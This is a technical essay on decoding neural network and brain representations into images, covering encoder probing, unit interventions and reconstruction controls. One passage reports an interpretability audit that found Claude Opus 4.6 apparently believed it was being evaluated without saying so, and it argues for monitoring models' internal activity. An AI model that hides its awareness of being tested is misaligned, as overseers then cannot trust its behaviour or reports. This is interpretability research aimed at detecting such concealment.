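Many self-supervised encoders are trained with a small extra network on top, called a projector, which researchers usually discard afterwards. The training loss applies to the projector's output and rewards ignoring changes such as cropping and recolouring. Bordes and colleagues trained separate decoders for the encoder's output and the projector's output. Images generated from the encoder's output hardly varied, and even the pictured animal's pose and size stayed the same. Images generated from the projector's output varied much more.

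They concluded that the projector, not the encoder, is mostly responsible for ignoring those changes. Classification results, which don't depend on an image generator, fit this conclusion. A linear classifier was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate with the encoder's output than with the projector's, so the projector had lost information useful for telling classes apart.

They also changed the input, as in the trailer example. They shifted a photograph, zoomed in and out, and removed or altered its colours, then decoded each version. The samples from the self-supervised encoders followed the changes in scale and colour, although training had rewarded the networks for ignoring such changes. The generator's biases can't easily explain this. Most ImageNet photographs are in colour, so a generator that received no information about colour would seldom produce several grey images in a row.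 The samples did not follow vertical shifts, but this is weaker evidence, because the decoder might have failed to use information about position.

RCDM also helped explain why a network had failed. One encoder, trained with cropping as the only alteration, gave 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. Samples decoded from its representation of a guitar had the right colours but not the shape of a guitar. This suggested that the encoder had learned to match crops by colour and texture, which researchers could then test by changing the colours of real photographs.

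### Decoding the predictions of I-JEPA

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) later used RCDM to examine what a network predicts about missing parts of an image. The paper introduced I-JEPA, a training method in which an encoder processes part of a photograph and a second network, the predictor, predicts the representations of the missing blocks. After training, the researchers froze both networks, averaged the predictor's output over each missing block and trained an RCDM to decode the average.

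The samples showed suitable parts in the correct pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while fine details and backgrounds varied. The researchers also decoded the encoder's own output, and those samples kept the objects and their poses. Samples from MSN, an encoder trained to ignore changes to the whole image, varied in pose, scale and number of objects.

Other measurements support part of this comparison. In a test that used simple classifiers instead of a decoder, and did not include MSN, I-JEPA scored 72.4 on predicting depth, while two encoders trained, like MSN, to ignore alterations scored 53.4 and 62.8. But the three scored about the same on counting objects.

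The paper also concludes that I-JEPA's encoder discards fine details and background information. The samples don't establish this, because the decoder received only the average of the patch representations. If a bird is in one patch and a branch in another, the encoder may represent both precisely, but the average may not preserve where each one was. The details that vary across samples were either missing from the average or not used by the decoder, but the separate patch representations may still contain them.

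### An apple labelled "iPod"

Even when the samples correctly show what a representation contains, they may not explain the network's decision. Ramesh and colleagues showed this with photographs of an apple bearing a misleading written label. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of possible captions. When the label read "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet from the same image representation, the generator usually produced apples and never iPods.

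Ramesh and colleagues describe their decoder as a way to see what CLIP's encoder is seeing. The result makes more sense as a difference between the information in a representation and how a classifier uses it. The representation evidently still contained the apple, but the caption naming the written word scored higher. Someone who used the decoded apple to explain the classification would wrongly expect "Granny Smith".

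The probabilities also exaggerate the disagreement. CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by a large factor, 100 in the released versions, before converting them into probabilities. With that factor, a difference of only 0.085 between two scores, which can range from −1 to 1, produces probabilities of 99.98% and 0.02%. The representation could therefore match "Granny Smith" almost as well as "iPod".

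In another experiment, Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog very slightly so that a network trained on labels would classify it as a lion. The images decoded from that network's representation also showed lions. For two self-supervised encoders, the decoded images still showed dogs until the alteration was large enough for people to see. Because decoded images can either match or contradict a classifier's output, the only way to tell is to run the classifier.

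### Comparing encoders with a simpler decoder

A plain decoder can be better than a generator for comparing two encoders, because it adds less of its own detail. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* used a plain decoder with four transformer blocks and a few layers that enlarge the image. The researchers trained a separate copy for each encoder on 115,000 photographs to minimize squared error.

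The researchers mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and give consistent representations to different views of an image. The researchers used two other encoders, CLIP and a large version of SigLIP2, to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original photograph. By both measures, SigLIP2's reconstructions were more similar to the originals at all four input resolutions.

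This is good evidence that SigLIP2's features make more of the image available to such a decoder. Both sets of decoders learned from the same photographs, so their knowledge of how images usually look can't easily explain the difference. The large SigLIP2 model might favour reconstructions from its own family, but CLIP gave the same result. But SigLIP and SigLIP2 were not trained on quite the same data, since SigLIP learned from English text and SigLIP2 from many languages. The comparison also can't show which of the added training tasks caused the difference.

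The researchers then ranked a wider range of encoders. InternViT, SigLIP2 and SAM, a network that outlines objects, did well at high input resolutions. The researchers attribute the ranking to both resolution and training on visual tasks, but the two are hard to separate here. SAM takes images 1,024 pixels wide and produces 4,096 feature vectors, while the CLIP models take images 224 pixels wide and produce 196. InternViT is also not a clear example of the benefit of visual tasks, because its training relied heavily on matching images with text and aligning its features with a language model. Only the SigLIP comparison held the resolution and architecture constant.

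None of these encoders has to compress the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the SigLIP features contain just as many. The experiments with random weights showed that this many features can preserve most of an image without any training. The ranking therefore measures how much detail a decoder can recover from an encoder's features, not how well the encoder recognises what the image shows.

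### Rotating the features to change colours

The same study tested how the features of SigLIP2 encode colour. The researchers swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and recorded the features before and after. They looked for a single matrix $Q$ that turns the original feature vector of each patch into the new one. They required $Q$ to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. They also required that applying $Q$ twice return the original features, just as swapping the channels twice restores the original photograph.

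When the researchers applied $Q$ to the features of new photographs and decoded the result, red and blue changed places and the rest of the image stayed almost the same. The decoded images closely matched those from photographs whose red and blue channels they had swapped. They also fitted a matrix without either requirement. It had nearly the same structure, leaving some directions in the feature space unchanged and reversing others.

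This is stronger evidence than an ordinary traversal provides, because the researchers fitted $Q$ to the encoder's response to real colour changes, without using the decoder. It supports the claim that a colour swap has a simple and consistent effect on the features. One could test that claim without decoding any images, by measuring the distance between the transformed features and the features of the colour-swapped photograph. The result doesn't identify a unit for colour, because $Q$ mixes all 768 numbers in a patch's vector, or show that the encoder uses colour for any particular task.

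A further experiment shows that a fitted matrix can have its own prior. The researchers fitted a matrix that turns the features of grey photographs into those of the colour originals. When they applied it to new grey photographs, the decoded images showed skin, grass and sky in their usual colours. A grey photograph contains no colour, so the matrix must have supplied it from the colour photographs used to fit it. This worked because the features already distinguished grass from sky. The decoded grass had the typical colour of grass, which gives no information about the colour of the particular lawn in the photograph.

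### From a whole representation to one unit

All these decoders receive a whole representation, so they don't directly show what one unit contributes. Switching on a single unit and setting the rest to zero would force the decoder to extrapolate, as in the AlexNet experiment. Perturbing dimensions is safer because it starts from the representation of a real image.

Bordes and colleagues changed groups of numbers in the vector given to the decoder. They started with a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and found the numbers that were most often non-zero among its nearest neighbours, mostly dogs without clothes. Setting those numbers to zero produced samples with clothes but no dog. Replacing them with values from another dog produced samples of that dog in various clothes. The second result is easier to trust, because a vector with so many zeros may be unlike any the decoder has received.

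*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to single units of a sparse autoencoder, where each unit determines how much of one dictionary direction to add to the rebuilt feature vector. The aim was to distinguish units that respond to nearly the same photographs. For example, if a unit is active on birds with pale tails, the photographs alone may not show whether it represents the colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight.

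For each patch $p$ of an image, they change unit $k$ as follows:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

Here $h_p$ is the patch's original feature vector, $z_{p,k}$ is the unit's activity there, $w_k$ is the unit's direction and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies the activity. If the activity is 2, then $\gamma=3$ adds four times the direction and $\gamma=0$ removes the unit's contribution. Because they add only this change to the original features, the sparse autoencoder's other errors don't affect the result. They change only the patches where the unit is most active, then run the last layer of the encoder and decode its output.

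They chose a decoder that produces an image in a single pass, partly because a diffusion model's many random steps make it less certain that the picture reflects the changed unit. In the tail example, increasing the unit's activation turned the tail feathers white, which suggested that the unit represents their colour.

### Checking the pictures of single units

Gu, Beattie and colleagues tested whether such pictures help predict a unit's response to new photographs. For each dataset, they selected 1,000 units and five pairs of test photographs per unit. The photographs in a pair had similar representations overall but activated the unit very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received different kinds of evidence about the unit and chose which photograph activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows some results for DINOv3 units.

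| Evidence about the unit | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activity | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus decoded changes | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activity | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus decoded changes | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Across four datasets and two encoders, adding the decoded changes alongside photographs with high and low activity improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, by at most 1.8 percentage points, but lowered it for DINOv3 on ImageNet. The consistency suggests that the pictures help a little. Photographs with low activity helped more in every case and require no decoder. A control that added pictures made by changing an unrelated unit would show whether the benefit comes from changing the right unit or from having more pictures.

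The study also measured how often a unit's response moved in the intended direction. For single units of the patch features, it did so only 64.4% of the time. The measurement seems to include re-encoding the decoded image, since the researchers attribute the failures to limitations of both the decoder and the sparse autoencoder. So in about a third of cases, a picture meant to show more of a unit did not activate it more, or one meant to show less did not activate it less.

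One possible reason is the difference between filters and patterns described earlier. The sparse autoencoder adds the direction $w_k$ to rebuild the features when the unit is active, so $w_k$ resembles a pattern. A separate set of weights, more like a filter, determines when the unit activates. Moving the features along $w_k$ therefore shows what the unit contributes to the rebuilt features, which may differ from what activates it. The image generator can also add things that usually accompany the change. Increasing a "boat" unit in the trailer photograph might add water around the boat, even if water has no effect on the unit.

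The results were better for units that describe the whole image. These units belong to a summary vector that the decoder can't use, so the researchers traced each unit's activity back to the patches and changed a combination of the patch units that influenced it most. The unit's response then moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

They compared this with changing the patches directly along the gradient, the direction that should increase the summary unit fastest. For all but small changes, the gradient method badly distorted the images, and the unit's response fell. The combination of patch units worked over a much wider range, and with more than 32 of them it also affected other summary units less. This suggests that the dictionary directions keep the features closer to those of real images. But the resulting picture shows the combined effect of many patch units, so we can't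 tell from it what any one of them represents.

### Decoders that produce text

Some decoders describe activity in words instead of pictures. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another model's activity into text and a second to turn that text back into activity. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activity but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a fluent description may contain details that the activity doesn't specify, like the water around the boat. The descriptions did become more informative during training. The researchers used them in an audit to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and they checked those findings with independent methods. In *Interpretability team priorities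 update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to monitor models by inspecting their activity directly, because more of their thinking may happen without appearing in their written reasoning.

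## Measuring how much of the image comes from the signal

When someone decodes a hidden unit with a powerful generator, the image may be convincing but depend very little on the recorded activity. Researchers who reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain scans face the same problem, and their controls for it are the most developed.

### The chain from activity to image

In most of these methods, a functional MRI scanner measures blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at a photograph. A translator, often a linear regression, turns the voxel values into the features that an artificial network would compute from the photograph. A generator then turns the features into an image.

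The same chain applies to a hidden unit when a researcher maps its activity to the input features of a ready-made generator. If the decoder takes the activity directly, as in the 2017 capsule network, there is no separate translator.

Brain data are noisy, so the same photograph gives different voxel values each time it is shown, and few volunteers can view more than several thousand photographs. Network activity has no such noise, and researchers can record it for millions of images. Failures caused by noise or too little data may not occur with hidden units. But with either kind of data, a generator can invent details, and researchers can select the best samples or use a test set that resembles the training set.

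### Good results on one dataset and poor results on another

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both draw a rough image from visual features and refine it with a diffusion model guided by CLIP features, some of which come from the photograph's captions. The translator learns to predict these caption features from brain activity, so the methods don't need captions for new photographs. The researchers compared both methods with an older one, iCNN, which predicts the features of VGG-19 and searches for an image that has them.

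On the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which both text-guided methods had originally used, all three methods captured much of what the photographs showed. The researchers then trained them on Deeprecon, whose test set contains photographs from categories absent from the training set, along with simple geometric shapes. The text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures, even for the shapes, but these were often very different from what the person had seen. The images from iCNN resembled the originals on both datasets.

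This comparison alone doesn't show that the overlap between training and test images caused the difference. NSD has more than three times as many brain recordings per person, so the text-guided methods may have had too little data on Deeprecon. Two of the researchers had also helped design iCNN and collect Deeprecon.

The realistic pictures of geometric shapes show why realism is weak evidence that an image is faithful. Suppose 10% of a method's images are faithful and all of those look realistic. If only 12.5% of all its images look realistic, a realistic image has an 80% chance of being faithful. If a better generator makes every image look realistic, that chance falls to 10%, even though the method is as accurate as before.

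### Shuffled brain data and the best of five

The original StableDiffusionReconstruction study generated five images for each test photograph and displayed the one most similar to that photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues ran a null-signal control to see what this selection could achieve by itself. They shuffled each voxel's values across the NSD test set, independently of the other voxels, so that the data no longer matched the photographs. When they generated five images from the shuffled data and kept the best, some of the results were still convincing.

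The examples come with no success rate, and even a low rate would produce enough matches to fill a figure. Suppose that photographs fall into 40 equally common types and that the generator picks a type at random. Each image then has a 2.5% chance of matching the photograph's type. If the generator makes five images per photograph and only the best is kept, the chance of a match rises to about 12% ($1-0.975^5$). With 1,000 test photographs, that would give around 120 matches without any information from the brain.

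Neither method's designers seem to have published a direct reply. But Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) had already changed how they displayed results from StableDiffusionReconstruction before the critique appeared. In *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, they again generated five images per photograph, but displayed three chosen at random and averaged the scores of all five.

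They also tested whether the generator had an unfair advantage because it had been trained on some of the test photographs. About 7% of the test photographs were in its training data, and removing them left accuracy at 74.3%. This rules out one kind of overlap but doesn't address the similarity between the photographs used to train the translator and those used to test it.

### A fairer test with human judges

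Another way to remove the generator's advantage is to show people two images from the same method, one decoded from the brain activity for the target picture and one from unrelated activity, and ask which looks more like the target. Both images are equally realistic, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, compiles results from tests of this kind. The table gives the scores for pictures the volunteers saw rather than imagined.

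| Method | Simple shapes | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 49.0% | 50.2% |

StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than guessing, which fits the result with shuffled data. Brain-Diffuser's images clearly depended on brain activity. It did best on complex scenes, most of which came from the same collection as its training photographs, but iCNN did better on shapes. The test used only six pictures of each kind, and a method could do well by getting the general type of scene right.

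A method can also lose the signal when activity is weaker. For the same complex scenes, MindEye2 scored 90.6% when volunteers saw them and 64.8% when they imagined them from memory. Brain-Diffuser fell only from 88.5% to 82.7%.

### What the predicted features could identify

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of NSD's photographs in two dimensions to find out why the text-guided methods did well on that dataset. The photographs fell into about 40 clusters, and a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each one. Training and test photographs shared these clusters and often had similar layouts. The number of clusters was estimated by eye, and such maps can exaggerate gaps between groups, but a separate measure of visual similarity also showed that test photographs had close matches in the training set.

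They then tested whether the features predicted from brain activity could identify the test photograph in a set that also contained all 8,859 training photographs. The success rate was nearly 0% with CLIP features and moderate with some intermediate VGG-19 features. This test is very hard because a prediction fails if it is even slightly closer to any one training photograph than to the test photograph. The CLIP predictions could therefore still have contained the photograph's general subject, even though they did not single it out.

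A further experiment tested whether the translator could predict features for a subject absent from its training data. The researchers removed one cluster of photographs, such as skiing, from the training set, then predicted features for the removed photographs. As a control, they trained on the same number of photographs with the cluster still included, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. When the cluster was left out, accuracy at identifying it was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, and many predictions fell in other clusters.

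Yet pairwise scores often stayed above 50%. A pairwise test measures only whether the prediction is closer to the correct photograph than to one other test photograph. If the prediction for a skiing photograph fell among snowboarding photographs, it would fail the cluster test but still be closer to the skiing photograph than to a photograph of a giraffe.

Shirakawa and colleagues calculate how high a pairwise score can be when the prediction contains nothing but the category. With $k$ equally common categories, and a probability $q$ of telling two categories apart, the expected accuracy in a large test set is

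$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

If $q=1$, accuracy is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten. A capsule decoder that ignored all 16 values and output one average image per clothing class could therefore score up to 95% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Output dimension collapse

The failure on new clusters has a mathematical explanation, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. Suppose that the translator is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Put the brain activity for each training photograph in a row of the matrix $X$, and its features in the same row of $Y$. The regression minimises

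$$\sum_i \|y_i - W^\top x_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

and the solution is $W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$. For new activity $x$, the predicted features are

$$\hat{y}=W^\top x=Y^\top\underbrace{X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x}_{m}=\sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

Brain activity determines the weights $m_i$, but the vectors $y_i$ are always the features of the training photographs. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of those features, whatever the person is looking at.

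For example, if two training photographs have the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every weighted sum of them has 0 in the third place. If a new photograph has the features (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. An actual prediction of (0.5, 0.2, 0) has a squared error of 0.69, and a better reading of the brain could remove at most 0.05 of that.

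With more training photographs than features, weighted sums of the training features may be able to reach every point in the feature space. Zhang and colleagues point out that the collapse is then a matter of degree. The penalty favours directions in which the training features vary a lot, so if the photographs form clusters, the predictions stay near those clusters.

Collapse can also occur without clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, show that a small number of training photographs is enough to cause it. They calculated the best possible prediction for each Deeprecon test image, using the features of the training and test images but no brain data. Images generated from the true features were nearly perfect. Images generated from the best possible predictions got noticeably worse as the training set shrank from 1,200 photographs to 150.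 Even with all 1,200, the unavoidable error in the best possible predictions accounted for most of the actual prediction error.

One remedy is to predict each feature from its own small selection of voxels. The weights $m_i$ then differ between features, so the prediction no longer has to be a single weighted sum of whole training vectors. Otsuka and colleagues find that this helps with small datasets when each feature depends on only a few voxels. Another remedy is to train on more varied photographs. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, a translator trained on few clusters never identified a new one, even with plenty of data, but it succeeded when trained on enough clusters. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

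Recording a hidden unit's responses to more images is easy, but more photographs of the same ten kinds of clothing would not remove the clusters. A unit's small size is also a limit, because a linear map from a capsule's 16 numbers can move the generator's features in at most 16 independent directions, however many images the researcher uses to fit it.

### The recovery check

The generator can lose information too. In a recovery check, the researcher computes the exact features of a known image and gives them to the generator, which rules out errors from the brain data and the translator. If the generator still can't reproduce the image, better brain data would not help.

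Both text-guided methods failed this check. Their images had the right kind of content but did not look like the originals, whereas iCNN's did. When Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately, the visual features behind its rough first image passed, but the CLIP features combined with the diffusion model failed. So the step that made the final image realistic also made it less like the original photograph.

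The check was also run on single layers of VGG-19. Adjusting pixels directly recovered an image reasonably well from features up to about the 11th of 19 layers. A weak rule about how images are structured extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. With the generator, some of the detail may come from its prior.

When a decoder receives a unit's exact activity, every ordinary reconstruction also checks what the decoder can recover. When a researcher first translates the activity into a generator's features, the generator needs a separate check. Suppose the pictures decoded from a sneaker unit never show laces. If the generator also omits the laces when it receives the exact features of a sneaker photograph, the researcher can't conclude anything about the unit from their absence.

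### Scoring an image by what the search optimised

In 2024, Naoko Koide-Majima and two colleagues reported that they could reconstruct imagined pictures by searching for images whose features matched those predicted from brain activity. Their main figures showed only one participant. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reran the published code and found that repeated runs on the same brain data gave noticeably different images. They could not consistently match the quality of the published examples, which may have been the best of many attempts, though this result doesn't prove it. The researchers who reran the code belong to the group whose iCNN method Koide-Majima's team had extended and claimed to improve on.

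Their clearest result came from searching for images that matched only the predicted CLIP features. The images they found looked very different from the targets, but accuracy was still about 75% in a pairwise test that compared CLIP features. It fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing when they compared pixels instead. The search had optimised the CLIP features, so the 75% mainly showed that the search had worked.

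As with networks trained to pass the re-encoding test, the remedy is a score that played no part in making the image.

The 2024 method also added random noise during the last 500 of its 1,500 search steps, intending to sample different images compatible with the same brain activity. The noise was so small that the images hardly changed, so their similarity doesn't show that the brain activity determined them.

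### A proposed measure of neural dependence

Zhang and colleagues combine the earlier null-signal controls into one number, which they call neural dependence:

$$\Lambda=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(\hat I(x),I_c)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(\hat I(x_{\text{null}}),I_c)\big]$$

Here $\hat I(x)$ is the image decoded from activity $x$, $I_c$ is the picture it should resemble, and $\mathcal{E}$ is any score of how well they match. The null activity $x_{\text{null}}$ comes from a different picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trials and over the generator's random noise, with the same random seeds for real and null activity. A second formula expresses the result as a share of the score above chance:

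$$\tilde\Lambda=\frac{\Lambda}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(\hat I(x),I_c)\big]-\mathcal{E}_{\text{chance}}}$$

The result depends on where the null activity comes from. Suppose a method scores 90% in a pairwise test where chance is 50%. With activity from unrelated pictures, it scores 50%, so $\Lambda$ is 40 points and $\tilde\Lambda$ is 1. With activity from other pictures in the same category, it scores 86%, so $\Lambda$ is 4 points and $\tilde\Lambda$ is 0.1. Nine-tenths of the score above chance therefore comes from the category. Any method scores about 50% in a pairwise test with unrelated activity, so only the comparison within a category adds much information.

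Using another picture's activity is also better than shuffling each voxel separately, because it keeps the pattern realistic. Shuffling can create patterns that no picture would cause, and the generator may produce an odd image for that reason alone.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data, so nobody knows how reliably it detects invented images. They also caution that a positive value within a category doesn't confirm every visible detail. For example, a method could decode a dog's position from brain activity but add a breed that the activity doesn't support.

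They also propose a checklist of ten items to report, including a null-signal control, a recovery check, the overlap between training and test images, and the rule for choosing which samples to display. They applied it to ten studies of imagery, and none reported all the items that applied to it in a form that others could check. None reported the recovery check or the analysis of overlap at all. One study fully reported a null-signal control, but it classified brain activity without producing images. These results describe what the studies reported and don't measure their quality. They scored the studies only once, did the scoring themselves, and added six of the items while scoring. Some of the studies are also older than the concerns that the checklist addresses.

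### Building activating images into the decoder

Another approach is to replace what the generator has learned from photographs in general with information about the neurons. *MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) reconstructs images from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. Its decoder uses each neuron's most exciting input, an image found by activation maximisation.

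Running a search on a living brain is difficult, so the researchers first trained a network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. They then ran the search on this network, keeping the image's contrast fixed. The decoder multiplies each neuron's image by a map computed from that neuron's response, combines the results across all neurons and passes them through a small convolutional network.

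In data from a mouse with 8,587 recorded neurons, MEIcoder's reconstructions had an average pixel correlation of 0.68 with the originals, compared with 0.56 for MindEye2, which uses large pretrained models. In two examples, MindEye2's reconstructions contained a woman's face and a giraffe that were not in the original images. MEIcoder was not the best on every measure, and a simpler method had a higher pixel correlation on simulated data from a cat's visual cortex.

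Removing the activating images from MEIcoder reduced its accuracy more than removing any other component tested. MEIcoder also reproduced artificial patterns unlike its training photographs, but the responses in that test came from the predictive network, not a real mouse.

These results suggest that activating images are a useful prior for reconstruction, at least in an area where many neurons respond to simple features such as edges. The decoded image still doesn't explain any one neuron, because the decoder combines the responses of thousands. A neuron's activating image is more direct evidence of what that neuron responds to.

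Sobotka and colleagues increased one neuron's response and recorded which visual patterns became stronger inside the decoder. They suggest that those patterns probably drive the neuron. But a decoder also learns patterns that accompany a response without causing it. They also raised the response to ten times its 99th percentile in the dataset, far outside the range the decoder was trained on. Showing the animal images with and without a pattern would directly test whether it drives the neuron.

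### Running the controls on a hidden unit

With a hidden unit, a researcher can run the same controls without a scanner:

1. Choose the test images, the number of samples per image, the random seeds and the score before decoding anything. The score should not be one that the decoder or a search has optimised.
2. If the method translates the unit's activity into a generator's features, run the recovery check first.
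3. Decode the unit's real activity for every test image.
4. Replace it with the unit's activity on an image of another class, and decode again with the same seeds. Then do the same with another image of the same class.
5. Keep every sample. If there is room for only a few pictures, choose them at random.
6. Compare the average scores for real and replaced activity, as in the formula for $\Lambda$. If the score is an error, subtract the real value from the null value.
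7. Leave one class out when training the decoder or translator, then decode images of that class.

In a capsule network, the researcher should replace the whole vector with one from another image, since shuffling its numbers separately could create a vector that no image would produce. Comparisons between images of the same digit matter most, because the mask already reveals the digit to the decoder. If the vector from another 7 produces a decoded image that matches the input equally well, the decoded 7 shows only which capsule was on.

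Decoding the average vector of all the 7s also helps. Suppose the squared error is 20 with the real vector, 50 with the vector of another 7 and 30 with the average vector. The 16 values then carry some information about this particular 7, but using them instead of the average reduces the error by only a third.

If the decoder receives a whole layer, replacing all of the layer's activity shows how much the decoded image depends on the layer, but not how much it depends on any one unit. To test one unit, the researcher should replace only that unit's value, preferably with its value for another image that produces similar activity in the other units. If the decoded image hardly changes, it came mostly from the other units or the generator, even if it matches the input perfectly.
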